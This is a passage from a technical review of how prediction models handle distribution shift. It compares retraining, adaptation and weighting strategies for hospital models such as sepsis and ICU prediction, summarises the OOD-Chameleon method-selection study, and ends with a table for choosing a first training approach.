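Newer data made a clearer difference. Adding the years 2011 to 2016 to a model trained on 2008 to 2010 raised AUROC by up to 0.049, and a model trained on the test period itself was up to 0.071 better still. For 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, the researchers estimated these mistakes:

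| Training data | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016, pooled | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, aligned with unlabelled patients from 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The newest model misses one more patient than the pooled one but raises six fewer false alarms. All the models use a 10% risk threshold, which balances missed patients against false alarms differently in each, so the builders should choose a threshold for each model before comparing mistakes. The newest model also isn't available at the start of the period, because the hospital must first collect the labels.

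More recent trials have varied the amount of labelled target data. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, used 216,536 intensive-care stays from three databases, one Swiss and two American. The best strategy depended on the number of target stays:

- Up to 8,000, fully retraining the source model on target data did best, followed by training on source and target data together.
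- From 8,000 to 32,000, supervised adaptation that aligned the features did best and varied least.
- Above 32,000, training on both sets together had the highest AUROC, and a target-only model came first on a measure that focuses on how many alarms are correct.

Fine-tuning, which Tranchellini and colleagues treat separately from full retraining, was consistently worse than the best option. This does not contradict the COVID-19 trial, because fine-tuning there updated the whole of a small network. The pattern also fits the three regimes found earlier in intensive care, in which external data help less as local data grow. Retraining needs only the source hospitals' model, while alignment needs their patient records.

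With far fewer labels, builders can weight existing models instead of retraining one. Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues (2026), in *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data*, combined pooled models with models from each site and used data from target patients to choose the weights. In simulations with a moderate shift and 25 target patients, the combination had an error of 0.016, against 0.028 for a target-only model. With no target patients, it was no better than the pooled model, and under the largest shift it was worse (0.103 against 0.080).

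Bayly and colleagues then predicted the onset of dementia at ten American research centres. With up to 100 target patients, the combination outperformed the pooled model at six centres, roughly matched it at three and did worse at one. The test sets were small, with fewer than 40 patients at the smallest centre. The pooled model was also a weak baseline because the few target patients made up only a small part of its training data, and giving them more weight would make the comparison fairer. The researchers suggest that the method works best when the sources include a similar centre, but it also outperformed the pooled model at one of the centres they cite as isolated.

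The best choice can differ between tasks, even at the same hospital. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) recommends adapting an existing model to predict deaths in intensive care but training a new one to predict discharge. On three external databases, discharge models trained from scratch had AUROCs of 0.823, 0.716 and 0.759, while those adapted from the existing Boston model had 0.815, 0.698 and 0.734. Discharge depends on free beds and local policy, so the relation between a patient's condition and the label differs between hospitals.

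*GreenRFM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a radiology model at a new hospital. Adjusting the model's normalisation statistics gave an AUROC of about 0.714, and training a new final classifier on local labels gave 0.768. A model trained only at that hospital reached 0.804, and full fine-tuning reached 0.821. The researchers infer that differences in labelling and disease frequency mattered more than differences in scanners. However, the new classifier was trained with labels and the normalisation adjustment was not, so the classifier's larger gain does not establish the cause.

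For a hospital with plenty of labelled data, outside data may add little. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), training on several sites improved only modestly on training with complete local datasets, and it helped most where local data were limited.

### Predicting the best training method from the dataset

All these comparisons require the builders to train every candidate. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) tried to use a description of the dataset to predict which of five training methods would work best: ordinary training, group DRO, repeating examples from small groups, dropping examples from large groups, or logit adjustment, which makes the model leave a wider margin around small groups.

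They first built hundreds of datasets by resampling face photographs from CelebA to control how unbalanced the classes were, how unbalanced an irrelevant attribute was, and how strongly the two were correlated. They trained a model with each method on each dataset and recorded its error on the worst group. They then trained a small neural network, the selector, to predict which methods would come within 5 points of the best. Its inputs were those three properties, the size of the dataset, the number of features and a measure of how easily a model could pick up the irrelevant attribute.

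They tested the selector on new CelebA datasets and on MetaShift, which contains cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. The average worst-group errors were:

| Choice of method | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, CLIP | MetaShift, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ordinary training | 57.8% | 49.1% | 47.1% |
| Best single method, in hindsight | 49.8% | 41.4% | 40.1% |
| Selector | 47.7% | 39.1% | 39.0% |
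| Best method for each dataset | 44.9% | 36.3% | 36.4% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from using one good alternative everywhere. The selector adds another 1 to 2 points, less than half of what a perfect choice would add. But builders would not know in advance which single method is best. On CelebA with ResNet-18, the method that had done best on the selector's training datasets had an error of 51.3% on the new datasets, 3.6 points higher than the selector's.

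Jiang and Teney read some rules from a decision tree that did almost as well as the neural network. Ordinary training or repeating examples is best for mild shifts. For severe shifts, dropping examples works well unless the dataset is too small, in which case logit adjustment is better. Group DRO is more useful with plenty of data and fairly large shifts.

The test covered only tasks with two classes and one irrelevant attribute with two values, and the main experiments required a label for that attribute on every training example. The researchers created the shifts by resampling and left tests on natural shifts between real domains to later work. They also used identical settings for all methods and trained to convergence, which may have put group DRO at a disadvantage, since it often needs early stopping. None of the five methods uses target data, so the selector can help the builders choose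 how to train a single robust model, but not whether to adapt one.

### From what is known to a first choice

For each situation in the table below, the builders should compare the first choice with a well-tuned pooled model, or with ordinary training if there is only one source.

| What the builders have | Kind of shift | First choice | What they must assume | Check | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
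| Many labelled target examples | Any | Target-only model, or source and target data together | The labels are accurate and future cases will be similar | Random held-out target sample | Whichever of the two did better |
| A few hundred labelled target examples | Any | New threshold or recalibration, then refitting | The source model ranks target cases fairly well | Held-out target sample, with the unchanged and target-only models included | Unchanged model, or more labels |
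| Unlabelled target inputs | Covariate shift | Pooled training with a strong pretrained network; reweighting if the model is simple | The same input calls for the same label, and the sources cover the target | Overlap of the inputs, size of the weights, small labelled audit | Unweighted pooled model |
| Unlabelled target inputs, or the target's class frequencies | Label shift | Correction for class frequencies | Each class looks the same in both places | Estimated frequencies against the hospital's own records | Uncorrected model until an audit is possible |
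| Unlabelled target inputs | Concept shift, or unknown | Labelling a random sample before adapting | The sample represents future cases | Local and source experts label the same cases | No deployment without human review |
| Several sources, no target data | Differences like those between the sources | Pooled training; anchor regression or a similar method as a rival | The next domain resembles the sources, or differs in the same directions | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Data from more varied sources |
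| One source | A range the builders can describe | Single robust model, through augmentation or named groups | Deployment stays within that range | Stress tests, including conditions absent from training | Use only in the conditions tested |
| Inputs that arrive only during use | Unknown or changing | Fixed model with monitoring | Problems will show up in time to act | Regular labelled audits; replay of recorded streams before any automatic updates | Return to the last tested version |
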